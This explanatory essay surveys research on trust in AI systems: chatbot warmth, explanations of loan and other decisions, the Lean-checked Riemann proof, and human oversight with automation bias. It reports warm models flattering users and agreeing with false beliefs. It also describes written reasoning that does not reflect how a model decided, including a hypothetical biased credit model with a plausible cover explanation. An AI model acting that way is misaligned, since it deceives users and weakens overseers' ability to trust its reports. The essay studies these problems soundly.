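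All five models date from 2024, and companies have since released far more capable ones, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Commercial developers may also train for warmth more carefully. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently. They suggest that training on answers that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists, might preserve both warmth and accuracy, but this is still an open question. Their experiment does show that a friendlier tone can come with worse answers, and users can't tell from the tone alone when this happens.

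### Does warmth win people over?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models rather than users, so their results don't show whether people trust a warm chatbot more. Several experiments in 2026 tested this, and in most of them warmth had less effect on trust than designers might hope.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them young, chat with versions of Google's Gemini model. For about half the participants, the versions differed in warmth and competence. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human-like, by 1.3 points, but competence made no significant difference to this rating. For the other participants, the versions differed in empathy. Trust rose by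 about half a point when the chatbot appeared to understand the user's state of mind, but not when it appeared to share the user's feelings.

The comparison between warmth and competence depends on how incompetent the worst chatbot was. The researchers instructed it to be minimally competent, and no company would sell such a chatbot. When products all sound fluent and knowledgeable, users have fewer signs of competence to compare, so warmth may matter more than it did in this study.

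Reani and colleagues varied an AI financial adviser's picture, name and writing style. A human photo and a human writing style made it seem slightly more human, but calling it "David" instead of "bot#156" did not. None of these changes had a significant direct effect on cognitive or affective trust. Participants who perceived the adviser as more human did trust it more, especially affectively, but this is only a correlation, and people who already like an adviser may be more inclined to see it as human.

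Participants with more cognitive trust saw less risk in following the investment advice, while those with more affective trust saw slightly more. The link with affective trust was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for participants' financial knowledge.

In an experiment by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 407 participants set a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. They first read a recommendation from experts, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some versions of the assistant expressed warmth through greetings, praise and emojis. Participants noticed the warmth, but it changed neither their emotional trust nor their trust in the assistant's competence. Warmth alone made the assistant less effective at lowering confidence in the experts, by about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. References to the participant's job or hobbies, used alone, had the same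 effect. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither.

In every version of the assistant, including the plain one, between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted who would follow it, but emotional trust did not. However, participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit the decision. Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the switches show that the assistant influenced participants, but not necessarily that they relied on it too much.

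Overreliance did appear in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a study by the same three researchers that gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could check anything on the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. When the chatbot was wrong, those using the warm version had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = .030, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). Warmth did not significantly change whether they checked.

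This is the best evidence so far that warmth makes people accept errors, but it is weak. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance in that case. Warmth may therefore have made people more agreeable in general, not specifically worse at spotting mistakes. Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

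Whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the chatbot's tone. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were far less likely to check, so a user's existing attitude probably matters more than a chatbot's tone in a single session.

The effects may be weak partly because ordinary chatbots already seem warm. Participants in both of the Yazan experiments rated the neutral version above the midpoint for warmth. The experiments also lasted minutes, whereas people become attached to someone over months.

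### Can a feeling be a reason?

Critics of emotional trust argue that it bypasses judgement and that companies can manufacture it. Warmth is certainly easy to produce. Ibrahim and colleagues needed a few thousand rewritten answers, and greetings and emojis were enough for the Yazan experiments. Warmth between people carries some information because the person showing it gives something up, as a colleague does by staying late to help. A company can offer kind words to a million customers at almost no cost, so those words are weak evidence of how it will act when its interests conflict with its customers'. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that relationships with AI assistants should not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement".

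The 2026 experiments suggest, however, that it is easier to make a chatbot seem warm than to make people trust it. People noticed when designers made chatbots friendlier, but their trust rose only a little or not at all.

Other scholars doubt that anyone's trust starts from evidence. In *Can We Trust Robots?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh contrasts two pictures of trust. In one, separate individuals consider whether to trust each other. In the other, trust is already present in their social relations before anyone deliberates. Annette Baier pointed out that infants have to trust their parents long before they can weigh evidence about them. Adults can't verify everything either, so they need some inclination to trust or distrust before they begin to check.

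The historian Ute Frevert treats trust as a feeling with its own history. Her *Vertrauensfragen* (2013) describes how politicians, banks and advertisers came to seek people's trust. In her account, trust involved feeling long before there were chatbots, and professionals were already trying to produce it.

Feelings can also carry information. A loan officer who has read thousands of files may feel uneasy about one before she can say why, and she would be wise to read it again. A customer's discomfort when an insurer asks for her medical history may reflect a real conflict of interest and lead to healthy distrust. But the officer's unease is informative because she has corrected her instincts over the years by seeing which borrowers repaid and which defaulted. Chatbot users often get no such correction, since someone who accepts a wrong answer about the world's forests, for example, may never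 find out that it was wrong.

In *The Decision to Verify*, participants' impressions affected how they responded to a chatbot's answers but were not a reliable guide to which answers were correct. Those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. Those who sensed that a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

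Coeckelbergh may well be right that feeling comes before calculation, but that doesn't make the feeling accurate. Emotional trust is a reasonable place to start if evidence can later change it. It becomes dangerous when it stops people from looking for evidence, or when they can't get any.

### Trust in a companion

AI companions are a harder case, because comfort may be what the user wants. If she wants a companion that listens patiently and doesn't judge her, its warmth is directly relevant evidence that it does this. The loan officer's reasons for ignoring a pleasant interface don't apply in the same way.

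For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in seven countries in November 2025 and analysed the answers of 1,343 who used AI chatbots for emotional support. The share of respondents who used chatbots this way ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom. Respondents came from an online panel, so these figures are not good estimates for whole countries. Kadambi and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of Americans reported emotionally intimate or even romantic relationships with AI, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as intimate.

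In one survey, users who found a chatbot more human, more private and better adapted to them trusted it more, and those who thought it biased trusted it less. Their answers about whether it understood their feelings, seemed to share them and seemed human formed a single impression. Kadambi and colleagues found that shared feeling did not increase trust when the topics included biology and history, so it may matter more when people want support than when they want facts. However, the two studies used different methods, and the survey can't show whether these impressions caused the differences in trust.

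More educated and better-off people tended to use a chatbot for support only if they trusted it. For older people and those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder, whether they used one depended on its practical benefits, such as getting help at any hour and not being judged. They relied on the chatbot without needing to trust it, perhaps because they had few alternatives.

Emotional trust seems to make a user willing to confide in an AI companion, and the workplace research suggests that evidence of competence can't replace it for that purpose. Confiding can help someone who has nobody else to talk to. But it also puts her in the situation where Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worst, in which a sad user tells a friendly model something false. If she says that her family would be happier without her, a companion that puts harmony first may agree. The comfort she feels is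 not evidence that the companion's advice is sound.

People may also readily follow such advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants acted on a chatbot's advice after one 20-minute conversation. Two to three weeks later, the advice had not measurably improved their well-being.

Users who confide in an AI companion also give information to the company that runs it. The survey linked trust to privacy as users *perceived* it, and a gentle voice can make a conversation feel private whatever the company does with the transcript. Users would need objective evidence to know how the company stores, shares and deletes their data. They would also need evidence about the model, because the company can replace it without changing the companion's name or voice.

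## Can people understand how an AI system reached its answer?

Users who want evidence about an AI system often start by asking for an explanation. They may want to know why the system gave a particular output, how it behaves in general, or who uses it and for what. In the plumber's case, the first explanation might be that his debts lowered his score, the second that the model underrates self-employed people in general, and the third that the bank also uses the score to set interest rates for the people it accepts.

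The plumber mainly needs to know why the bank refused him and what else it does with his score. Knowles and colleagues report that researchers expect people affected by a system's decisions to care more about why it made them than how it works. European data protection law gives the plumber some right to an explanation. The loan officer needs to know how the model behaves in general to tell which files deserve a closer look. The reasons given in a single file may then help her find a mistake. Auditors and regulators also need to know how the model behaves in general. The system's purpose matters most to the public, and Knowles and colleagues cite a warning that attention to how AI works can distract people from debating what it should be for.

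### Two explanations of one refusal

Most research on explanations concerns single outputs, and two kinds are especially common. A feature attribution shows how much each input affected the score. A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the result.

A very simple credit model might start every applicant at 50 points, add 1 for each €100 of monthly income, and subtract 1 for each €500 of debt and 6 for each missed payment. The bank approves anyone with 60 points or more. The plumber earns €2,600 a month, owes €9,000 and has one missed payment on file, so he scores 50 + 26 − 18 − 6 = 52.

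A feature attribution has to compare him with somebody. The table compares him with a typical applicant and then with a typical self-employed applicant.

| Input | Plumber | Typical applicant | Effect on his score | Typical self-employed applicant | Effect on his score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,600 | €3,000 | −4 | €2,400 | +2 |
| Debt | €9,000 | €5,000 | −8 | €8,000 | −2 |
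| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Score | 52 | 70 | −18 | 58 | −6 |

The plumber's debt lowered his score the most when he was compared with the typical applicant. When he was compared with other self-employed people, his missed payment lowered it the most, and his income raised it. Both explanations are correct, but the bank chooses the comparison. If it compares him only with other self-employed people, he won't see the 12-point gap between them and everyone else.

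The counterfactual explanation differs from the others because it identifies the smallest change that would have altered the result. The plumber needs eight more points, which he would have if he owed €4,000 less or earned €800 more a month. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the designer weighs a euro of debt against a euro of income. He could therefore be told, truthfully, both that his missed payment was the main problem and that he should pay off €4,000 of debt.

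Real credit models are rarely simple sums, so researchers use software to estimate how much each input contributed to the score. One popular method, LIME, runs many slightly altered copies of an application through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the inputs. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that such methods often give conflicting results for the same case.

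Even an accurate explanation may not show whether the decision was right. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König discuss an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That may well be an error, but it would show only that the model goes wrong somewhere among applicants similar to her, which is true of most models. Her own refusal could still be correct.

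Freiesleben and colleagues also point out that a bank could train many equally accurate models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve the plumber, his refusal depended partly on which one the bank picked. They prove that, if his data are correct, the probability that such a model misjudges what the data warrant is at least about 30%. An explanation of the one model in use would not reveal this.

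### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

Explanations would still be valuable if they helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the same year Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested feature attributions on apartment prices. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) list the apartment-price study among many experiments in which people with AI advice and explanations did no better than the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done alone.

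Newer experiments have mostly found the same pattern, including with chatbots that give fluent explanations. For *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had 306 people judge loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the advice. Others could also consult explanations, including SHAP and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or through a chatbot. The explanations raised agreement with the model from 74% to between 85% and 89% but did not significantly improve accuracy.

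Explanations did harm when participants were right at first and the model was wrong. Participants without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with a chatbot that ran on a large language model. Participants with that chatbot also understood less than dashboard users about which inputs mattered to the model. He and colleagues suspect that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

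Two other studies found little benefit either. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), Cau and Spano gave 288 people eight loan applications each. Feature attributions did not significantly improve accuracy in the planned test. A later exploratory analysis suggested that counterfactuals helped, although participants found them harder to understand. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or students' grades. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but written explanations still made them follow both correct and incorrect AI predictions more often, and did not measurably change their accuracy.

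Three studies from 2026 measured separately how often people accepted an AI's right answers and how often they caught its wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time and 20 people per group. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems that most participants could not readily solve, with an AI that was right half the time and 25 people per group.

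| Study and type of explanation | Accepted right answers, without → with explanation | Caught wrong answers, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: reasons for the AI's verdict | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
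| Cohen and colleagues: reasons for the answer | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

In the car experiment, explanations slightly improved people's accuracy, but apparently only because people agreed with the AI more often. This helped because the AI was right 75% of the time, but it would hurt if the AI were usually wrong. Even the most accurate group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, less than if they had accepted every recommendation.

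Arguments for and against an answer seem more promising because they improved both figures. But each group in that experiment judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The logic questions are the clear exception. Participants who saw explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also did better than the AI itself, though they still missed more than half of its errors. Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and found that explanations did not help. In one of these experiments, 27 people raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy barely changed, at 49%, but they became more confident.

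### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld explain such differences by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. One of their examples is a maze. If an AI's only output is "there is a way out", the user must trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall. She and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.

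However, the explanation has to fit the question. A path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out. If the user asks which of three exits is closest, they need to see the shortest path to each one.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In all five tests where the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the combination did so only three times, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its stated confidence. A feature attribution typically doesn't allow people to check the answer. The plumber's loan officer can see that debt lowered his score by eight points, but she can't tell from that whether he would repay.

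Fok and Weld proposed the theory to explain results that were already known, so later experiments are a better test of it. The findings of Cohen and colleagues fit the theory fairly well, because a reader can follow a logical argument line by line and notice a gap, while a description in words is harder to compare with a visual pattern. But Fok and Weld had classified an earlier test with written explanations of logic questions as one that did not allow checking. Cohen and colleagues also found that the AI's explanations worked much better than ones written by experts. People's ability to check an answer therefore seems to depend on both the task and how the explanation is written.

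Another approach is to give users the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues gave 208 people an AI fact-checker that displayed two source documents in the same window. Almost two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and participants cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. Participants checked less when they also had a written explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often participants followed wrong advice. All participants had access to the evidence, so the experiment could not measure how much the evidence helped.

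In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants saw a chatbot's claims about a dataset. Some could click through to the analysis behind each claim, while other groups could not. Those who could tended to give incorrect claims lower accuracy ratings than people who had no explanation did.

### Why a model's stated reasoning can mislead

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not be a record of how the model reached its conclusion, even though it looks like one. A model chooses each word through a vast calculation that the text doesn't display. Developers train models to reach correct answers and to write explanations that users like, and a model can do both without describing that calculation accurately.

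Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess loan applications, and an applicant's surname affects the result. The model might still write a sensible explanation about his debts. A loan officer who read only that explanation would find nothing wrong. To detect the surname's effect, she would have to change the surname, run the application again and compare the results.

Palod and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 that found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that correct reasoning and correct answers are only loosely correlated. They add that leading AI companies show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text.

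Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is genuine. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the original reasoning texts and 83% of one-sided arguments that a different model had written afterwards. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with a model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. They noticed fewer errors the more they agreed.

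Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, an accurate account of the process matters less than it seems, as long as the user can check the answer. If software solves a maze, for example, the user can check that the path is valid without knowing how the software found it. People also often reach an answer quickly and work out their reasons afterwards. This argument is convincing for mazes, but a loan applicant can't check a prediction about himself and has to rely on the reasons the bank gives. If the bank gives a reason that played no part in the decision, he could spend a year paying off debt and be refused again.

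### The Riemann hypothesis: certainty without understanding

Checking can sometimes replace understanding almost entirely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and came without a paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

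A proof in Lean consists of steps so small that a program called the kernel can check each one against fixed logical rules and reject any that breaks them. Nobody needs to know how Claude found the steps or how often it makes mistakes. Durán's reliabilism would require evidence that Claude is reliable, but here only the kernel has to be reliable.

People still had to make sure that the check itself was sound. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

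1. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the original hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against a bug, he used a second kernel that other programmers had written independently, and it found no errors. Only the first of Buzzard's questions required people to understand the mathematics, and for that they had to read a short statement rather than all 17 million lines.

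These checks show that the hypothesis is true but not why. Mathematicians will want to know why, because they hope to use the ideas in a proof to solve other problems. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of AI models, but it still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. A proof that people can read may also be wrong. At about the same time, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by a human author, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

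### Why a loan refusal has no such check

A computer cannot verify the plumber's refusal in this way, because his file does not determine whether he would repay. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical data, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation of the data could tell them apart, because the outcomes differ for a reason the data leave out, such as an accident next year. If the loan officer follows the same advice for both, a researcher who judges her decisions by their outcomes will count one as appropriate and the other as a mistake. Fok and Weld would instead judge them by whether the AI was likely to assess such cases better than she could.

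Many decisions about people also lack an agreed definition of a correct answer, whereas mathematicians know exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must show. A bank and its applicants may disagree about what makes a refusal fair, and the bank seldom finds out which of its refusals were wrong.

People can still check parts of the decision. A computer could prove that the bank's software applied its formula correctly, and an auditor could compare past scores with actual repayments. The plumber is often the best person to check the inputs. If an explanation shows that he lost six points for a missed payment, he may have a receipt showing that he paid on time. That correction would raise his score to 58, still two points short, so he would also have to show that the bank had overstated his debt by €1,000.

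## Can a human overseer catch an AI system's mistakes?

The plumber can correct the bank's record of his payments, but he can't see most of the errors a credit model might make. Banks, hospitals and public authorities therefore often assign an employee to watch the system. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a growing number of studies show that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part in the process. That comfort is justified only if the overseer notices and corrects errors without adding too many of her own.

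### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. An overseer must be assigned the role, so a colleague who happens to spot an error does not qualify. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much rarer and less severe it makes harm, so signing off every file is not enough if it doesn't reduce harm.

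One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It marks suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist then examines the scan and writes the report. To monitor the tool, she needs signs that it is going wrong, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. These are three of the four conditions that Schlicker and colleagues set for judging a system's trustworthiness. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and it must still be possible to correct the mistake. If she spots a missed bleed after the patient has gone home, changing the report may come too late.

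Gaube and colleagues distinguish three grades of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** The overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The radiologist reads the scan by herself if the tool can't process a blurred image.
- **Error detection:** The overseer recognises a wrong output and decides whether to override it. The radiologist sees that the tool has marked a harmless calcification as a bleed.
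- **Synergy:** The person and the system together do better than either would alone. The radiologist has to correct the tool when it is wrong and also leave it alone when it is right.

She can't do all of this from her own desk, so the framework divides oversight into at least three layers.

| Layer | Overseers in the brain-scan example | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
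| Real-time | Radiologists on duty | The tool's output for each patient | Correct the report, alert the stroke team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Error patterns across many patients | Restrict, retrain or suspend the tool |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audits, incident reports, patients' claims | Order retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

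The Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why the second layer matters. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, which is not enough to work out these rates.

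The framework came out of expert discussions at a 2025 seminar. Gaube and colleagues have tried it as a template in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, filling in the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. Nobody has yet shown that organisations with such a plan catch more errors.

### When an override helps

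An overseer can catch many errors and still make a system less accurate. Suppose the system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The overseer catches a share *h* of those errors, but she also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. Assume that every override reverses the outcome, as it does when the only options are to approve or refuse a loan. She then fixes h × e of all cases and spoils f × (1 − e) of them, so accuracy improves only if:

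h × e > f × (1 − e)

For example, a credit model that decides 1,000 applications with an error rate of 5% makes 50 errors. An overseer who catches 40% of them fixes 20. If she also overturns 20 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.1%, there are 50 errors again. The table shows how this break-even rate changes with the model's error rate.

| Model's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she fixes (40%) | Correct decisions | Share she can overturn before accuracy falls |
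|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 700 | 17.1% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 950 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 990 | 0.4% |

More accurate AI systems are harder to oversee. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the overseer has to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one to fix as many errors as she introduces. At an error rate of 1%, she has to be 99 times as likely. Someone who overrides at random is equally likely to override wrong and correct decisions, so she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

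People often fail to tell an AI system's mistakes from its correct verdicts. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for every 100 cars, participants who were given no explanations fixed 10 of the AI's errors but overturned about 23 of its correct verdicts.

The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible outcomes, because an overseer can then catch an error without fixing it. For example, a doctor may rightly reject the AI's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one.

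Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the brain-scan tool clears 900 patients, five of whom have a bleed. A radiologist who reviews these scans finds two of the five and raises a false alarm about 18 healthy patients. The number of errors rises from 5 to 21, yet most people would want her to do the review. It prevents two missed bleeds but causes 18 needless follow-ups, so it does more good than harm if a missed bleed is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Multiplying the left side of the condition by the harm that a corrected error would have done, and the right side by the harm that a wrong override does, accounts for this difference.

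Somebody has to choose those weights. The bank loses far less from a wrong refusal than the plumber does, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether reviewing refusals is worth the cost.

### Automation bias

The share of errors that people catch depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The last column combines these rates for the 40 later images, on which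 the suggestions alone were right 70% of the time.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

When the less experienced radiologists changed the AI's suggestions, they introduced more errors than they corrected, and even the most experienced were barely more accurate than the AI. These results overstate the problem in a real clinic, because the AI was simulated, no patient's health depended on the ratings, and systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens at work.

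An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers apparently took a missing mark to mean that the breast was healthy.

Experience may protect some overseers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it. Each group had just 30 readings, so this result doesn't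 outweigh the mammogram study, in which wrong suggestions misled experts too.

A short course may not be enough to make up for a lack of experience. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI consulted a language model about six cases. Half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may still have done some good.

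In another study, doctors given the same wrong advice lost about as much accuracy when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. People may defer to any confident adviser, in which case replacing the AI with a senior colleague would not remove the bias.

### Overseers with biases of their own

Overseers who resist a machine's advice can also cause harm. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict whether criminal defendants would get into trouble before their trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that oversight can introduce errors and biases.

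The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

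About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

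Yet the professionals rejected much of the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to accept an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's preference for men still affected the professionals' choices. Such a pattern only appears across many pairs of applicants, so detecting it requires systemic oversight.

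Most participants in the experiment would have earned significantly more if they had followed every recommendation from either AI, including the discriminatory one. An overseer who overrides discriminatory advice to be fair may therefore appear to make errors by her employer's standard.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, points to a gap in the law. Oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, but when a company uses a hiring system, it is unclear whether its overseer must follow the developer's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed standard, it is difficult to show that automation bias distorted the overseer's decision.

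A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered many experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. People who are worse than the system at a task will usually struggle to tell its errors from its successes, which helps to explain this pattern.

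Sánchez reports a trial of 50 doctors working on complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with ordinary reference material scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors make fewer errors for doctors to catch.

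### The Swedish mammography trial

A breast screening trial in Sweden shows that people and AI can work together well. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or by radiologists working with AI. They published the final results in January 2026. The table combines figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis.

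| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, and had 44% less reading work. The last row is the best check on what they missed, because it counts cancers found after a normal screening result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. If the lack of an AI warning had made radiologists as much less vigilant as it did in the eye-tracking study, these cancers would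 probably have been more common with AI.

The work was organised very differently from the experiments in which people did badly. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

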